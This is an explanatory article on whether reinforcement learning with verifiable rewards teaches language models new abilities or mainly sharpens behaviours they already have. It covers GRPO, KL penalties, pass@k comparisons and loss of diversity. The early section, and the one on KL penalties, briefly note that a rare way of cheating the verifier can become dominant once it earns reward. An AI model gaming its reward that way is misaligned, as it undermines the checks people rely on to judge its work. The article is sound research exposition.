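# Does reinforcement learning mostly bring out behaviours a language model already has from pretraining?

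## What the sharpening view claims and how the training works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after a much longer first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning has made these models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how. Some think it teaches the model new abilities, while others hold the sharpening view, that it mainly raises the probability of behaviours the model could already produce.

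Researchers always compare the trained model with its base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning under study. This is usually the model straight after pretraining, though some experiments start from one already tuned to follow instructions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, state the sharpening view that the abilities of trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Their main evidence is that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reply that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards and that a more detailed reward can lift it.

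The answer also matters for understanding what happens when rewards are flawed, as they often are. Models often improve even when many of their rewards are wrong, and a rare way of cheating can become dominant during training once it earns reward. Both facts would be less surprising if training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. Most of the public evidence comes from open models with roughly 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

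Zhou and colleagues proposed a forerunner of this idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", in their 2023 paper on the LIMA model. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use in its answers. Their evidence came from training on example answers, not from reinforcement learning.

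### What pretraining leaves behind

Pretraining adjusts a network to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to any mathematics problem. Some of the probability falls on correct solutions, perhaps more on wrong ones, and some on text that doesn't answer the problem. Yue and colleagues, who worked mainly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, noticed that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text when the prompt contained no worked examples. The same models still solved hard problems if sampled enough times.

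Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this distribution by training the model to imitate example answers, which can come from any source, such as a person, a search procedure or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning in its basic form trains the model on its own answers, and only the scores come from outside. Most of the argument for the sharpening view is based on this difference.

### One training step

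The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program called the verifier checks each answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) credits Lambert and colleagues with the name and adds checks on form, such as whether an answer follows a required layout. The standard version does not grade the reasoning that leads to the answer.

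A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The company DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts, to save the cost of a second network that older methods use to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO compares each answer with its siblings instead. One step runs as follows:

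1. Take a prompt and sample a group of answers from the current model. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. Run the verifier on each rollout to get its reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the network so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, useful steps and wasted ones alike.

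If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Mroueh gives the general formula for a prompt on which the model succeeds with probability p. A success gets √((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). At a success rate of one half, these are +1 and −1. With one success in 64 rollouts, the success gets +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly when one occurs. On prompts that the model mostly solves, it penalises each remaining mistake more strongly than it reinforces each success.

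GRPO also discourages large changes to the model. It clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, so that a single update gains nothing by pushing the ratio beyond a set range. It can also subtract an optional penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the base model. The strength of this penalty considerably affects the final model.

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, the network learns nothing from those rewards. Each reward equals the mean and the spread is zero, so the formula in step 3 becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets all the advantages to zero. The penalty, if there is one, can still change the network, but it carries no information about which answers were good. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system,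 reports that the number of prompts with all-correct rollouts keeps rising during training. To address this, it samples extra prompts and discards those on which the model scores 0% or 100%.

Discarding a prompt that the model always solves does little harm. Prompts that it always fails are a bigger problem, because training can't reward a behaviour that never appears in a rollout, however good it is. A correct solution with a probability of 0.1% has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight rollouts, and about a 6% chance in a group of 64. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples before a group contains both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the probability of success. This is three samples when p is one half, a thousand when p is 0.1%, and about a million when p is one in a million.

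Clay and colleagues tested the point on a deliberately simple task, producing one film quotation word for word. The reward was 1 if the quotation appeared and 0 if not, with a penalty for rambling. They took four Qwen models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often each produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after training:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
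| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst, so size does not explain the order. To test whether the starting probability does, the team changed it. They fine-tuned copies of each model towards the quotation, which raised the starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and all four copies then ended above 92%. They fine-tuned other copies against the quotation until the rate was 0.00%, and all of those stayed at 0.00%. This is a very clean demonstration, but the task is harsher than most because it accepts only one exact string, whereas a mathematics problem usually has many acceptable write-ups.

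### The reweighting rule

For behaviours that do get sampled, a simple model of training treats each prompt as a choice among a handful of behaviours, such as different routes to a solution, and follows their probabilities over time. In its ideal form the rule is:

rate of change of a behaviour's probability = its current probability × (its reward − the average reward)

The average is over everything the model currently does on that prompt. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe how evolutionary game theorists use the same equation to model the spread of a strategy through a population. A behaviour's growth depends on its reward relative to the others, so a mediocre behaviour becomes more likely if the rest are worse, and less likely once better ones have raised the average above its own reward. Its growth is also multiplied by its current probability,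 so a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero stays there. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO this way in *Rate or Fate?* and conclude that RLVR can "sharpen and reweight reasoning paths already present in the base model" but cannot reliably take a model beyond them.

Plain policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, changes the probability of rare behaviours more slowly than this. Hennes and colleagues trace the delay to an extra factor of the behaviour's own probability. A language model stores scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand samples has its score raised only once in a thousand samples, and each raise adds little to its probability because softmax scales the change by the behaviour's current probability.

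Suppose a behaviour has a 0.1% probability at the start and is the only one that earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the ideal rule raises its probability to 50% in about 7 units of time. In the two-behaviour model of Rad and colleagues, the plain update needs about 1,000 units. Dividing by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, cuts that to about 63. These units do not translate into training steps, but the ratios explain why a rewarded behaviour can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. In the film-quotation experiment, Qwen2-7B plateaued for about 40 steps before it improved quickly.

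The two versions also differ in how they affect correct answers. Under the ideal rule, two solutions with the same reward keep their ratio, so if one starts three times as common as the other, it stays three times as common. Rad and colleagues show that under the plain GRPO update, the most common correct solution gains probability until it has replaced the others. If real training behaves like this, it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and also narrows the set of right ones.

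### Where training ends under a penalty

Where the process comes to rest depends on the penalty for leaving the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new model, of the logarithm of new probability divided by base probability. It is zero when the two models agree. A coefficient, beta, sets the price of each unit of divergence, and training then maximises:

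average reward − beta × KL divergence from the base model

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the best possible distribution in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of one answer, adding a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero. The logarithm of new over base probability must then equal reward/beta plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives:

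new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/beta)

In the earlier example, a behaviour with a 0.1% share is the only one that earns a reward of 1. If beta is 0.1, its weight becomes 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22.03. Everything else earns 0, so its combined weight stays at 0.999 × exp(0), or 0.999. The rewarded behaviour's new share is 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999), or about 96%.

Someone who puts a question to the model once sees a complete change, from one success in a thousand to about 24 in 25. Yet the base model could produce the behaviour all along, and with some 3,100 samples it would produce it at least once with the same 96% probability. The result is quite sensitive to both the starting point and beta:

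| Base probability | beta = 0.2 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Li and Liu explain the jumps by comparing the odds of a rare behaviour and a common one. The rare behaviour overtakes the common one when its reward advantage, divided by beta, exceeds the logarithm of how many times more likely the common one was before training. In the example that logarithm is 6.9, so the rare behaviour passes 50% once beta falls below about 0.145. A smooth change in beta can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, and a rare way of cheating the verifier would grow in the same way.

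GRPO tilts the model towards success more strongly than the table shows, because it maximises the normalised reward. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is never above one half, so dividing by it at least doubles the gap between the rewards for success and failure. With Mroueh's version of the formula, the success rate in the worked example ends above 99.999%. Mroueh also proves that GRPO always settles at a higher success rate than the base model's, provided that the base model's rate is not zero.

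These formulas assume that the probabilities of answers to one prompt can change independently of those for other prompts. Real networks do not meet this assumption because they use the same weights for every prompt. An update that rewards a step in one problem can therefore raise the probability of the same step in another, and with it the probability of a whole solution that no rollout has yet contained. The formulas give reason to expect sharpening when a behaviour is considered on its own, but they do not settle how far a network can generalise from the behaviours it is rewarded for, so one can still argue that reinforcement learning produces new abilities through such generalisation.

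### Three meanings of "latent"

Whether the model in the worked example has gained a new ability depends on what counts as latent in the base model. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models seldom settle this by themselves. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a trained model shows a new behaviour, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked it, produced it rarely, or had been exposed to it in the pretraining data.

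Li and Liu try to define capability elicitation and capability creation in terms of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviours already in that set, while creation changes the set to include behaviours that were out of reach. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may create capabilities and reinforcement learning may only elicit them, so the training method alone does not determine which has happened. Their position paper has no experiments, and they concede that there is no single agreed way to estimate accessible support, which depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget. The term is still more useful than "latent", which covers at least three different claims.

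The weakest is that the behaviour has a nonzero probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so in this sense every possible text is latent in every model, including proofs that no one has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge as much when they remark that with an astronomically large number of samples even picking tokens at random would hit on a correct solution. If this is all that "latent" means, the sharpening view is true whatever happens and predicts nothing, and its rival cannot even be stated. (Many experiments sample with a setting that cuts off the least likely tokens, which does make some texts strictly impossible. That is a fact about the setting more than about the model.)

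A substantive version of the sharpening view says that the base model already produces the behaviour within a feasible number of samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a modest example, using 29 school-level mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%, so these solutions were not especially rare. Li and Liu call such gains tail reweighting and warn that they are easily mistaken for the creation of new behaviour because the benchmark improvement can be large.

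If the sharpening view is right, the base model should solve nearly every problem that the trained model solves, given some stated number of samples, and the trained model's lead should shrink as both get more attempts. A problem that the base model never solves should stay unsolved after training with a 0/1 reward. For the rival view to be right, there must be problems that the trained model solves reliably and the base model fails even with a very large number of samples. Any such claim has to state the number of samples, which should be at least as large as the number used in training. A run that samples 64 answers to a prompt on each of 20 passes draws 1,280 in total, which gives about a 72% chance of finding a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers. A test with only 64 attempts by the base model could easily miss that behaviour, making it look as if training had created it.

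"Latent" can also mean that the model has the component skills but has not yet combined them. A model may reliably factor quadratics and reliably count integer solutions, yet almost never do both in the right order within one answer. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates this case from the sampling question by measuring the component skills and the full solutions independently. Even when both sides agree on these observations, those who say training "brings out" what was there can call the combination latent because its parts were, while those who judge by what the model could do in practice will call it new. Li and Liu call it creation if ordinary sampling could not reliably get through the intermediate steps, and they expect it to need help beyond a final 0/1 reward, such as search, tools, or credit for partial progress.

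Clay and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a base model that was already instruction-tuned, on a single competition problem, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Training with a 0/1 reward raised its accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2%. A reward that also gave credit for any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%, and some of the model's solutions combined the steps differently from the reference solution. The team concludes that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours to which the base model assigns almost no probability.

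The results support the narrower claim that the behaviour was sharpened much faster, because by the sampling test a behaviour at 3.9% is one that a few dozen samples would find. The copy that started at zero, after fine-tuning against the correct answer, never produced that answer under either reward, though it learned to collect partial credit and its average reward rose to about 0.6. The five intermediate results also came from the known solution, so the reward included information that an ordinary verifier lacks. The comparison does show that starting probability is not the only factor, since the film quotation began at nearly the same rate, 3.5%, and a 0/1 reward alone raised it to 99.9%.

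A stronger test of combination would use a task that the base model fails at any practical number of samples, show separately that the model has the component skills, and then train it with a reward that does not give the solution away. If the trained model still fails, even the generous reading of "latent" overstates what training can bring out. If it succeeds, the sharpening view holds only if having the component skills counts as already having the combined behaviour.

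## Comparing base and trained models by pass@k

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, reported an early sign of sharpening. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, to compare an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model scored higher when the team sampled several answers to each problem and kept the most common one, but not when they counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct. They concluded that training had made correct answers more prominent among the model's likely outputs without improving its "fundamental capabilities". They thought their method might be partly responsible, since they had trained only on questions from the instruction-tuning stage and had sampled answers in a simple way.

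The second measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues made it the main test of the sharpening view, which predicts that the trained model's lead over the base model will shrink as k grows.

### The estimator and the crossing

Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Yue and colleagues instead use an estimator that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for code generation. For each problem they draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute:

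pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. When k equals n, there is only one subset, so the formula gives 1 for a problem with any correct answer and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each plot, so the right-hand ends of their curves, where the base models lead, don't benefit from averaging over subsets.

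Two problems are enough to show how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.01, while the trained model solves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.0005. Average pass@k is then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.502 |
| 11 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.560 |
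| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

At k = 1 the average mostly reflects A, where the trained model is much better. By k = 11 the base model nearly always solves A too, so its advantage on B gives it the higher average. The base model needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of solving B, while the trained model needs 1,386.

Training can cause such a drop on B without penalising correct solutions to it. About 92% of groups of eight rollouts on B would contain no correct solution and so give no training signal, but updates from other problems would still change the shared weights.

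### What Yue and colleagues tested

The experiments covered three fields, mostly with trained models that other teams had released:

| Field | Base models | Trained models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
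| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The team's own | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while the programming models first went through instruction tuning or imitation of a stronger model. For most comparisons, the team sampled at temperature 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and top-p 0.95, which cuts off the least likely ones. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Both models got the same prompt, without worked examples. The team drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

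In all three fields the trained models led at k = 1, and the base models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

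A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so the team read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, they removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model had sound solutions to four of six.

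These counts are small, and it is hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean that a text is more likely under the model. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each model and measured their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the low part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like answers the base model tends to write.

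This supports the sharpening view, but it covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token the model was certain of, yet the base model would almost never sample that token.

### Algorithms and length of training

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) to test whether the choice of algorithm matters. Each run used 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. Pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. If the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling on pass@1 after training, every algorithm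 was still at least 40 points below it.

The number of training steps mattered more at large k. These are the team's results for GRPO, in per cent:

| Steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

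By step 150 the model had made most of its gain on held-out problems and lost less than a point at k = 256. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at that k. Most of the loss came after step 150. At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems. In the last 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but only 1.2 on the held-out ones. At least part of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training too long on a small set of problems.

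### The contrast with distillation

Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its much larger R1 model. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they plotted, while the version trained with reinforcement learning did not. They infer that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from the stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning works with what the model itself produces.

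Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, made a more controlled comparison, starting every run from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and testing on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. A copy fine-tuned on reference solutions solved more problems than the base model at every k, including 24 more at k = 4,096. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at k = 4,096. At k = 1, however, a GRPO copy scored 23 points higher than the base model, while the fine-tuned copy scored 12 points higher.

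The comparison is informative but uneven, because the fine-tuned copy received written solutions and the others received only scores. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that the trained model has nothing new to pass on in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. In the conference version of that paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions sampled at different stages of DAPO training. The model improved more when the solutions came from later stages, and with solutions from the finished model it almost matched that model's pass@1 score. Reinforcement learning had evidently produced better solutions to train on than the base model usually writes, though a strong sharpening account would allow for that if the base model wrote equally good ones on rare occasions.

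### How reliable the crossings are

Yang also asked whether the crossings that Yue and colleagues plotted could be due to chance. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead computed the difference between the models on each problem and drew a confidence band around the whole curve. Yang counted a crossing as confirmed only if the entire band was above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one.

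Yang applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, which were trained from Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 1,000 problems and 128 answers to each. On the plotted averages, all four base models overtook their trained versions, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the 7B Qwen pair passed the test, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real, because the test easily misses small losses. For one 1.5B model, Yang estimates that 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would reveal a real loss of the expected size only 21% of the time.

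Adding problems helps detect a loss much more than adding attempts does. For another model, Yang had an 88% chance of detecting the loss with about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% with the same number spread over 1,000. AIME 2024 is very small by this standard, with 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points of pass@k.

The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing, because a cut-off answer usually counts as wrong. DeepScaleR-1.5B started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and that base model writes longer answers than its trained version. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed but the result failed the test, and at 32,000 it passed.

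Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set and tested four trained models on them with the 32,000-token limit. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, which had an unusually long training run, both fell below their shared base model and ended 2 points behind it at k = 128. Neither of the two 7B models showed a reliable loss. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model throughout, and Skywork-OR1-7B ended level with its own. The crossing is therefore a real effect in some models but does not occur in all of them, and these losses are much smaller than the 9 points on Minerva.

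### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Even a well-measured crossing of the pass@k curves could be misleading if the base model's successes at high k are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that can rule out implausible answers would have a higher chance.

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. Another language model, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each chain of thought several times, and the team read some of the disputed cases themselves.

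They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter metric the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The 2025 version of the paper presents this as an improvement at all values of k. The later version qualifies this claim. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of those problems by the stricter standard with enough attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found their 9-point gap in favour of the base model.

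The team also offers an explanation of how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the rollouts reason correctly, then in a large group the average advantages under GRPO are:

- correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

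σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, correct reasoning gets about +1.46 and faulty reasoning about −0.36, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The argument is compatible with sharpening, because it describes how training increases the share of correct reasoning that the model already produces.

The metric depends heavily on the judge. An 8B model may miss errors in long solutions, or it may accept a trained model's solutions more readily because they are written more tidily. Some faulty reasoning also survived training. On problems where the model's answers had become almost always correct after 400 steps, the median share of those answers with correct reasoning was only about 0.7. GRPO could no longer correct the faulty reasoning in the rest, because every rollout for such a problem earns the same reward. The AIME result shows that ordinary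 pass@k can overstate what a base model can solve, but Yue and colleagues still found sound solutions to most of the hard problems they checked by hand.

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because models seldom pass a full set of tests by guessing. The results there depend on the model. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossing with Code-R1 and DeepCoder, but *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that training raised pass@k on LiveCodeBench by around 10 points at every k from 8 to 64, for 7B and 14B models. Wen and colleagues repeated the 7B comparison with up to 1,024 attempts and found that the trained model stayed ahead on most versions of the benchmark. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the gain on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, where the gain on the newest LiveCodeBench version was still 5 points. The paper attributes the difference to AIME's small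 range of possible answers.

All these base models had already learned from stronger models' solutions. They may therefore have started with component skills that an ordinary base model lacks, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning can extend every model's abilities in the same way.

A success in formal theorem proving is even less likely to be a lucky guess, because a program checks every step of the proof. The results there support sharpening. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO substantially raised the success rate at 1 to 16 attempts, but that the improvement shrank with more attempts. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain every case in which a base model catches up with the trained one.

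### What a solution within k attempts establishes

Even if the base model solves a problem within k attempts, with sound reasoning, whether training seems to have added anything still depends on the choice of k, because no value of k marks the point where an ability begins. In the two-problem example, the trained model scores higher than the base model at 10 attempts, lower at 256 and almost the same at 10,000, although neither model has changed.

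Results at one value of k are also a poor guide to results at much larger values. Yang gives the example of two problems that a model solves in one of 1,000 attempts and one of 100,000 attempts on average. With 256 attempts at each, the model would most likely solve neither, but with 4,096 it would have a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second.

A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. This is realistic when there are tests for a program or a proof checker. For most questions it is not, and a model that is right nine times in ten is then far more useful than one that is right once in a hundred. Yue and colleagues accept this, and say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value. Power sampling tries to match the reliability gained from reinforcement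 learning without any training, by favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

The average can also hide gains. At k = n, the difference between two models is simply the number of problems that only the trained model solved minus the number that only the base model solved, divided by the total. Yang reports the losses on the 1,060 competition problems, and the gains follow from the differences:

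| Trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model | Difference at k = 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 14 | 22 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 | −0.1 |

Even the two models that fell behind solved some problems that their base model had missed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found the same mix of gains and losses during training. The model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning does teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

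The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because samples of this size can miss rare solutions. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 53% chance of failing all of 128 attempts and about a 28% chance of failing all of 256. We therefore can't conclude from a crossing that training added nothing, or from a few newly solved problems that it created an ability.

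### Loss of diversity as a separate effect

The crossing is mainly evidence that training removes old solutions, rather than that it adds no new ones. Losing diversity doesn't necessarily reduce pass@k. If a model comes to solve a problem in one way instead of five, as Rad and colleagues predict for plain GRPO, it still solves the problem. Pass@k falls when the model settles on a wrong answer.

Yang measured this concentration in controlled runs. The Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts. It gave 4.0 to 4.4 after GRPO training, compared with 8.6 after fine-tuning on reference solutions. The most common answer made up 51% of the base model's attempts and 83% to 85% of attempts after GRPO.

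The effect of training varied greatly between problems. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang calls problems like the second one "locked". They made up about 2% to 3% of the total in the models that crossed, and when Yang removed them, every crossing disappeared. On the 1,060 competition problems, the two 1.5B models gave the same wrong answer to a locked problem in 51% to 58% of their attempts. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake.

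Yang's explanation is that problems with the same success rate can differ in how their wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong answers are scattered, no single one competes strongly with the right answer, but if they cluster on one plausible mistake, training that makes likely outputs more likely can strengthen that mistake, especially when no rollout in the group succeeds. The mistake can then be hard to undo. When Yang gave the ProRL model the start of a correct solution to each of nine locked problems, it never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens and reached it in 17% of attempts from the first 4,096.

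When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which might be expected to preserve the base model's range, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly.

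Other changes to the training do better. *Rewarding the Unlikely* explains that a method meant to improve pass@k at large k must reinforce rare correct solutions in particular. If training raises the probability of a correct proof by a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%, the chance of finding it in 32 attempts rises from 27.5% to 32%. The same relative increase from 50% to 60% changes almost nothing, because 32 attempts would almost certainly have found the proof anyway.

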